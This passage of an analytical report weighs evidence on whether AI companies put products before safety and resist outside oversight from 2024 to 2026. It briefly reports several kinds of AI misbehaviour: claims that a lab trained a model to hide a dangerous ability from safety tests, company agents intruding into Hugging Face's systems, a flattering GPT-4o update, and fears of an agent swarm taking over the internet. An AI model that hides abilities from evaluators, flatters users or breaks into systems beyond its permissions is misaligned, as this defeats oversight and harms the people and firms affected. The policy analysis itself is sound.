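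An early version of the charge came from interviews for a report on the dangers of advanced AI, which the US State Department commissioned from a company called Gladstone AI. The company's staff spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Perrigo (2024) recounts what some of the employees told them in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. One described a "lax approach to safety" that came from a desire not to slow down work on more powerful systems. Another said their laboratory expected to build an AI with human-level abilities soon but could not adequately contain one.

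An expert with direct knowledge of one laboratory said the laboratory was gaming its safety tests. Developers who know the questions in advance can adjust a model until it passes. Teaching a model to hide a dangerous ability this way is easier than removing the ability, so a passing score may be very weak evidence that the model is safe.

Gladstone did not name the speakers or their employers, so these claims are almost impossible to check or rebut. The four companies did not immediately respond to Perrigo. The interviews do show that some employees were complaining about management's incentives two months before the best-known resignation. But managers may want to build faster for reasons other than money, and the employee who complained of a lax approach did not distinguish the desire for speed from the desire for money.

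### Leike's resignation and the promised computing power

Jan Leike made the charge under his own name. He and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. In his resignation posts of May 2024, Leike complained of "shiny products" and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He ended with an appeal to his colleagues, saying he believed they could "ship" the culture change OpenAI needed (Goldman, 2024).

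When OpenAI announced the team, it publicly committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to its work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that. Managers also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

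The wording of the promise left the schedule open. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and most of it at the end. OpenAI disbanded the team about ten months after the promise. By then the team should have had roughly 4 per cent of the total under an even schedule, but less than 2 per cent might have been enough if OpenAI planned to provide most of it at the end. The team's low share therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. It is still hard to excuse, because the promise covered only chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and should have become easier to keep as the company acquired more.

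Nobody has shown that the chips the team was refused went to products. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five people told Kahn that the team's access to chips got worse after that, and sources said Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing to argue for its budget. On this account, internal politics caused much of the shortage. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start.

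Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep improving. They also described a different approach, which emphasized rigorous testing of models in development more than theories for controlling future ones. This could be an honest disagreement about method, and many researchers learn more from real models than from theory. But it does not explain why OpenAI had promised so much computing power to the other approach less than a year earlier.

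### Disbanded teams

OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team to other parts of the company, and several safety researchers chose to leave. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures after Leike's and Sutskever's, including that of another co-founder, John Schulman. According to Georgetown Law, nearly half of the OpenAI researchers who worked on the safety of human-level AI reportedly left in the months after OpenAI disbanded the team.

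In February 2026 OpenAI also dismantled its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that human-level AI benefits all of humanity, according to Axios, which cited Platformer. Joshua Achiam, who had argued against part of the June 2024 letter, led the team and later became chief futurist. By August 2026 he and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had left the company. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) gives the company's version, in which separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

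A company that closes a safety team has not necessarily stopped the work. Researchers who move into product groups may see problems sooner and fix them more easily. They may also lose a manager whose only job was to argue for safety, and report instead to someone who has a launch date to meet. Comparing the staff and computing power assigned to the same tasks before and after each reorganisation would show whether the work continued. Without those figures, the closures are weak evidence of commercial pressure. The mission alignment case is weaker than the Superalignment one because it involves no known broken promise or refused request.

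### One week to test GPT-4o

The testing of GPT-4o in spring 2024 is much better documented, because OpenAI staff confirmed the central facts. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that, according to three people, members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risk to meet a May launch date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before testing began, the company had invited employees to a party to celebrate the product.

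The evaluations took one week. A member of the Preparedness team said this was enough to complete them, but acknowledged that the schedule was "squeezed". The team had prepared with dry runs and had human testers waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the internal advisory group to expect little time to review the results. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future.

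In April the team had agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed which version OpenAI released, but managers had arranged to release one in May whatever the testers found in the newest version.

Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and no catastrophe followed its release. That makes the rushed schedule less dangerous in this case, but it does not help show that the process was adequate, because a safe model would probably have passed either a hurried test or a careful one. The case resembles the rushed test that Jacob Hilton had imagined when he defended the June 2024 letter, except that the public found out about this one because employees spoke to a newspaper, anonymously because they feared retaliation.

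### Shorter tests in 2025

Complaints continued after the promise of more time. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times cited eight people in April 2025 who said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess new models, and that the tests had become less thorough. GPT-4's testers had six months in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one current tester called the change "reckless" and said the company should be growing more cautious as its models improved.

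OpenAI replied that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that the reports of reduced testing were unfair. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* includes that reply and quotes a former employee who wrote about how little staff knew of the company's commitments: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it."

A comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the decline in testing. Developers can automate tests they once did by hand, and a modest update may need fewer tests than a new kind of model. The length of the testing period is therefore a poor measure of thoroughness. A better measure would be a list of the tests OpenAI planned and completed for each release, with the hours experts spent trying to make the model do harm.

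Georgetown Law records that OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and GPT-4.1 on 14 April, in each case before publishing a safety report. Late safety reports prevent outsiders from objecting before a product is in use, although they do not prove that the tests were late. Within two weeks of the GPT-4.1 launch, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, but it described that release as an error of judgement rather than the result of a deadline.

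Profit and rivalry explain the 2025 reports about equally well. OpenAI was racing Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and it would have lost revenue if customers left for any of them, whether or not that rival was careless. Honest disagreement explains the reports less well, since the people complaining about the tests included those who ran them.

### Anthropic's rewritten safety framework

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote its concern about rivals into a published policy by narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose a catastrophic risk. Under the new policy, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

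The clause applies the usual argument against pausing, that careless rivals would pull ahead, only to a company without a significant lead. A company with one can use a pause to gain time for safety work. The weakness is that Anthropic decides what counts as a significant lead. Amodei said in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic doesn't consider a few months significant, its promise to delay would almost never apply.

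The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives". He blames the companies for the race itself because, in his view, they spent years stalling laws that would have bound their rivals too. If he is right, companies that helped stall those laws cannot easily justify continuing by saying that their rivals would not stop.

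Other conduct by Anthropic around the same time does not fit a simple profit motive. It refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic gave up government business, but its app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, which may have made up for some of the loss. The episode also supports Anthropic's view that one company's restraint may achieve little, since a rival stepped in at once.

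Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic on 9 February, before the new framework. He named no decision in his letter and left partly to write poetry, so the letter is not clearly a protest against the rewrite. His resignation is compatible with commercial pressure at Anthropic but adds very little evidence of it.

### Safeguards that annoy customers

A company can also give way to commercial pressure after a launch, by loosening the filters that stop a model from answering dangerous questions. In autumn 2026 Anthropic updated two of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, after customers complained that the models refused too many legitimate requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, the filters would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60 per cent less often on cybersecurity.

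Customers clearly influenced this decision, but it did not necessarily reduce safety. Suppose that 95 of every 100 interventions had blocked harmless questions. A better filter could then avoid 85 of those interventions and still block the five dangerous requests. A looser filter could also cut interventions by 85 per cent, but partly by missing dangerous requests. Judging the effect on safety requires knowing how many dangerous requests each version catches, which the fall in total interventions does not show.

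### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped work on a major model for safety reasons twice in two weeks, following its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July. Until then, critics could reasonably say that they had never seen a leading company do this. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) explains that a model at that level can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and Altman said the release would take "a little longer".

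OpenAI went further on 18 August, reporting in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences and tested them with attacks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model was aligned. The new rules caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the added monitoring increased the computing power needed for the activity it covered by about 20 per cent.

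OpenAI lost money and time to these measures while it was preparing to sell shares, and it took them without waiting for its competitors. Both facts count against the claim that the company always puts products first. OpenAI paused even though its closest rival, Anthropic, had said a few days earlier that it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

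OpenAI had commercial reasons to pause as well. A company whose models break into other firms' computers can expect lawsuits and worried investors. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that the effort was legitimate and that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, thought OpenAI should have paused Astra earlier, right after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026). The pause therefore suggests that OpenAI will pay for safety once a danger is visible and expensive, but it is weaker evidence that the company will do so beforehand.

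OpenAI later said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. It warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. A company that wanted only to maximise sales would have had reason to allow fewer interruptions.

### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported his argument that six weeks is "substantial" in this industry because American companies are so closely matched.

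The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff and AI agents can keep improving their methods, and the postponed run can use whatever they find.

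Anthropic's second commitment might matter more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The model behind these figures depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research, and the group that built it wants a much longer pause than Anthropic does. But Amodei himself had written in September that "even an extra year or two" for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

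However, the estimate of two to three days does not show that Anthropic sacrificed nothing, because a delay can be expensive even if it achieves little for safety. To judge the company's motives, outsiders would need to know what the delay cost it, and they know little about that. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic's documents record the original start date. In its share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which it explained as a way to protect the model from theft. Such protection serves safety, but it also keeps a valuable product away from competitors. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, the blogger accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

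Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, 11 days after trading began. Investors evidently did not expect it to do the company serious harm, though some funds had to buy the shares because a stock index was adding them at that day's close. The postponed training run did not delay the products that earn money now, and Anthropic had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. It has also held back general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve, which could reduce sales more directly. Amodei says that Anthropic made earlier sacrifices too, holding back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably giving up much of a lead of several months.

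Amodei wants a law that makes every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) complains that Anthropic won't adopt such a wait unless its rivals do. A company that fears its rivals would be expected to accept a strict rule only if it binds everyone. A company that wanted to look responsible without giving up much might make the same offer if it expected no such law to pass. Anthropic's conduct while Congress debates a real bill would help to distinguish between these motives.

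Competition from China may justify less haste than executives suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the United States might keep most of its lead. This argument does not address an American company's worry about losing ground to domestic competitors.

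### Which motive fits which case

| Case | How well established | Motive the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews of March 2024 | Anonymous claims about unnamed companies | Unclear |
| Computing power for Superalignment | Several sources agree that the team got far less than 20 per cent; OpenAI did not reply | Disputed: products, internal politics or a preference for other methods |
| One week to test GPT-4o | OpenAI staff confirmed the timetable | Commercial: the launch date came first, though the tests could still change which version went out |
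| Shorter tests in 2025 | Eight sources; OpenAI disputes their account | Profit and rivalry together |
| Anthropic's "significant lead" clause | Published policy | Rivalry, with an obvious commercial benefit |
| Sharma's resignation and the end of the mission alignment team | Both happened; no specific conflict is known | None |
| OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 | Announced by OpenAI, with reported costs | Safety, once the danger also threatened the business |
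| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Disclosed by Anthropic; outsiders have not verified the dates | Safety at an unknown cost, within limits set by rivalry |

Only the GPT-4o case nearly meets every condition of the charge, and even there OpenAI says that the testers finished their work. The evidence supports the claim that launch dates and competition have at times determined how much safety work a company did and how long the work could take. It is too thin to support the broader claim that companies choose products whenever safety gets in the way, which the delays of 2026 contradict. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reaches a similar view of Anthropic, which he thinks sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. Such inconsistency would be a poor safeguard for a model that could do catastrophic harm, even if profit had never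 been the reason for it.

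## Whether the companies resist outside oversight

According to the June 2024 letter, AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight. A company's dealings with legislators and regulators are a more direct test of that claim than its launch dates. Much of the record of these dealings is public, and it differs between companies and over time.

### Why weak rules might pay, and why strict ones might

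Weak rules save a company the cost of outside tests and of staff to answer regulators' questions. They also save time, since a company three months ahead of its nearest rival could lose that lead while waiting three months for an approval. And they let the company keep secrets, such as valuable training methods or embarrassing test results.

Strict rules can also be profitable for a large company, because they may hurt its smaller rivals more. A hypothetical law that costs every developer $50 million a year would take 0.5 per cent of sales from a company that sells $10 billion a year, and half of all sales from one that sells $100 million. Strict rules may also win the trust of customers and investors, and prevent harsher rules after an accident.

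Companies would probably act differently depending on which of these incentives drives them. A company that wants weak rules would probably praise regulation in general but object to most actual bills, especially to inspections and penalties. It would prefer voluntary promises, or a national law milder than the state laws it replaces. A company that wants to keep rivals out would probably support expensive licences, resist exemptions for small developers and ask for limits on products it does not sell. A company worried mainly about the danger would probably accept rules that are stricter for it than for its rivals, and inspectors it neither chooses nor pays. Since one company can have all these motives, its position on particular clauses reveals more about them than its support for "regulation".

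### The record since 2024

- August and September 2024: OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and let the state sue them over severe harms. It argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic wrote, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies publicly backed it, but the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it.
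- 2025: Anthropic backed SB 53, a narrower Californian law about publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents, which also protects some whistleblowers. It has supported New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as well, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.
- 2025: Some politicians in Washington tried to pass federal pre-emption, which would have stopped states from regulating AI without putting any federal law in place. Amodei publicly fought it.
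- June 2026: Amodei asked for compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).
- Summer 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts safety bill. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general seek penalties. OpenAI's version had none of this, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

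OpenAI's conduct fits fairly well with what one would expect from a company that prefers weak rules. It supports a national framework but has not said how that framework would treat openly released models, and the Massachusetts clauses missing from its preferred version would have given outsiders power over it. A company might oppose such clauses for innocent reasons, such as thinking that tests on a fixed calendar waste effort or that 50 different state laws would be unworkable. But self-interested reasons lead to the same lobbying, and in both cases outsiders end up with less power.

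Anthropic has supported several binding laws and the stricter Massachusetts bill, which does not fit the charge that it avoids oversight. But supporting a law is easier than being constrained by it. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one compliance framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its real decisions. A law gives outsiders little control if companies can satisfy it with a document written for that purpose.

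Google and Meta have said less about their positions in 2026. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that when the July petition appeared, Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely". They also report that Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman had both called for an international watchdog to vet frontier models. Supporting such a watchdog is easy because it does not exist yet and nobody knows what it would forbid.

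Anthropic and OpenAI both obeyed when the Trump administration ordered restrictions on their powerful new models in 2026 on national security grounds. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Their compliance is weak evidence of goodwill, since few companies would defy the government on national security. But it does show that a government can stop a release within days, even without a law written for AI.

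### Money in politics

OpenAI president Greg Brockman's donations to the political fund Leading the Future fit the letter's premise better than any statement by OpenAI, because the fund opposes the kind of law that would give outsiders some oversight of AI companies. But his donations don't necessarily reflect company policy.

People who want stricter AI rules also fund political activity. Wang (2026) alleges in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a Stanford Review investigation, that effective altruists planned a campaign to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about extinction from AI. Wang describes a network of political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits, advocacy groups, politicians and industry figures.

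If Wang is right, warnings from people in that network are less independent of one another than they look. But planning a campaign is normal in politics and does not make its claims false. The same is true of Leading the Future, whose donors may sincerely believe regulation would do more harm than AI. Spending on either side is better evidence of what donors want than of how dangerous AI is.

### The petition "Pacing the Frontier"

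*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was the clearest sign that insiders' views had spread to management. The statement, a few sentences long, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They say society may therefore need the option to buy time, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for a joint slowdown do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

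A GitHub user saved a copy of the list on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the list had grown to 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever, who was by then at his own company (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

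Amodei was the best-known chief executive to sign. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, as did OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Altman did not sign, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. But he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed the text.

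The signatories did not mention extinction or ask any company to slow down, admit inspectors or support a particular law. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, complained that the petition opens with AI's potential benefits. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the complaint and partly agrees, but thinks the vagueness was deliberate and right because it let people sign whether they feared extinction or only wanted the government to have a plan.

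The number of signatures is less impressive as a share of the workforce. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, divided early counts by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn and got 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The figures are rough, since the workforces include salespeople and recruiters who may never have seen the text. Senior researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate.

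### What changed when executives signed too

The 13 people who signed the June 2024 letter made demands of the companies, and Neel Nanda was the only current employee among them to give his name. In 2026, Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who had since joined Anthropic, signed a petition alongside their own senior colleagues. Fewer than a quarter of the petition's signatories were anonymous.

An employee who signs alongside the chief executive risks much less than one who signed in 2024, so the signature is weaker evidence of conviction. Some people at Anthropic may even have felt pressure to sign. But executives know more than most of their staff about unreleased models, and they have more to lose if the government takes the request seriously. Their signatures make it hard to dismiss the fear as the view of a few disgruntled researchers.

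The demands changed along with the signatories. The 2024 letter asked companies for changes they could have made within a week, such as ending non-disparagement agreements. The 2026 petition asked a government for something that may take years, and management could support it without changing how it treated employees, regulators or the public. The petition is therefore good evidence that industry leaders worry about speed, but almost no evidence about whether they will accept oversight. Jason Wolfe, a signatory at OpenAI, went further than the petition in his comment. He wanted to begin with stronger domestic transparency about training, internal use and safeguards, because he considered that information essential to democratic decisions.

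### The race argument as a table

Executives and employees both attribute the lack of restraint to competition. Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The invented numbers below show how it works for two companies, A and B. Each number combines profit, influence and safety, and higher numbers are better for the company.

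| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

Now suppose a government fines any company that races, and the fine is worth 2 points. Racing alone then yields 2 instead of 4, and racing together yields −1 instead of 1. Each company does better by slowing down whatever the other does, so both slow down and get 3. A company that really is trapped in this dilemma has an excuse for not slowing down alone, but it should want a law that slows every company equally, including itself. The race doesn't excuse lobbying against such a law.

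Competition also doesn't excuse resisting measures that barely slow a company down, such as disclosing incidents, answering a regulator's questions and leaving employees free to speak. The excuse is also weaker for a company that is well ahead. If A's lead let it slow down while B raced and still get 2, slowing down would be better for A than racing, which yields 1. Executives who tell investors that their company is far ahead, but tell legislators that it can't accept any delay, are assuming different payoffs for each audience.

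The table would also change if racing alone were so risky that it was worth only 2 to the company that did it. Each company would then slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and the companies would need a way to check on each other more than they would need fines. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute calls this situation "Trust", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Its model has three other possible worlds. Both sides pause in "Safe Harmony", both race in "Preemption", and in "Subversion" the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Which world the players are in depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and how sure they are that the prize exists.

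All these tables include only the players' gains and losses. The public bears much of the risk from a race but isn't one of the players, so an outcome that both companies like could still be bad for everyone else. This is a reason for outside oversight even if the companies cooperate.

### Amodei's essay of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed a way out of the race in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that he saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because of the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors and because of the intrusion into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the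 whole internet using a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises and can report incidents. Amodei cites the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
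2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all expressed support the same day, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk's support was more limited. He said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not reduce the risk of an accident inside a company, like the one in July.

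The evaluators are the part of the plan most relevant to oversight. By late November Anthropic had begun working with some, but thezvi concludes that neither company has given the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. The promise went well beyond what the 2024 signatories asked for, and the companies fell short of it because of the same conflict over secrecy that had divided the signatories from OpenAI.

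Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the plan, though its third step depends on both. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The New Indian Express finds a tension in the essay, because Amodei wants the United States to slow down while using controls on chip exports to widen its lead over China. The newspaper also doubts that anyone could verify a limit on self-improvement. Satellites can count the missiles capped by the arms treaties that Amodei takes as a model, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

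### The lawsuit over an agreement to slow down

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the chief executives' statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors that would leave customers with a less valuable product. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs say the coordination began with the July petition.

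The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. The plaintiffs' legal theory is plausible, but public praise for an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal. The petition is even weaker evidence, because its signatories asked for government action, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption.

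Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman answered that companies need not wait for an exemption or a law to begin, according to AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). They may both be right, because a shared limit on the speed of training requires an agreement between companies, but admitting evaluators or publishing test results does not.

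On 3 September, the sponsors of the New York, Illinois and California safety laws called for a pacing framework that the companies would negotiate together and third parties would verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. State legislators can't waive federal antitrust law, so a company that did as they asked could have ended up in court. Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it doesn't explain why a company would oppose a law, since a law would remove that obstacle.

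### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics argue that the companies want regulation that would benefit them. Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued decades ago that this is the normal result of regulation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* applies the idea to the September essay, arguing that Amodei's plan would create a cartel of established companies at the expense of start-ups. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* likewise suggests that acting on Amodei's fears would conveniently crush his competition.

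Amodei usually replies that the rules should be lighter for smaller companies, a feature of his proposals that *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) also discusses. This answers the objection about start-ups, because in the example of the $50 million law, the company with $100 million in sales would be exempt. It would still have to pay once it grew large enough to compete, but by then it could better afford to.

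Exempting small companies does not help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei points out that a developer cannot withdraw such a model or repair its safeguards after release. But Anthropic sells access to closed models, so limits on open ones would help its business whether or not they made anyone safer. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others have raised this concern. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban, but it did not join the 235 companies that signed a letter in July defending open weights, though OpenAI signed late.

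Two of Amodei's other positions count against the charge. In his November essay, he outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of self-improvement. He wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had complied. A company hoping to use regulation to protect itself would normally want one national law instead of many state laws, and would want compliance to shield it from liability. Taken at his word, Amodei is asking for more legal exposure than Anthropic has now.

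Sacks also has an objection that does not depend on Amodei's motives. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compares an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and says it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China". The objection is about harm from delay, so it would apply equally to a regulator that no company had captured.

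Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects to the plan coming from Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf does not think the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei does not claim that it should, and has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. They disagree more about who should design the outside checks than about whether they are needed.

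The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. It also objects to METR, which takes no money from AI companies, because one of METR's funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. That family connection is indirect, but Accenture has an obvious reason not to offend a company that is paying it $1 billion. A regulator could remove that reason by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the industry. Several bills to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in December 2026. A company that supported a clause requiring this would be giving up the control over its evaluators that the voluntary arrangement lets it keep.

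## Company structures meant to restrain the profit motive

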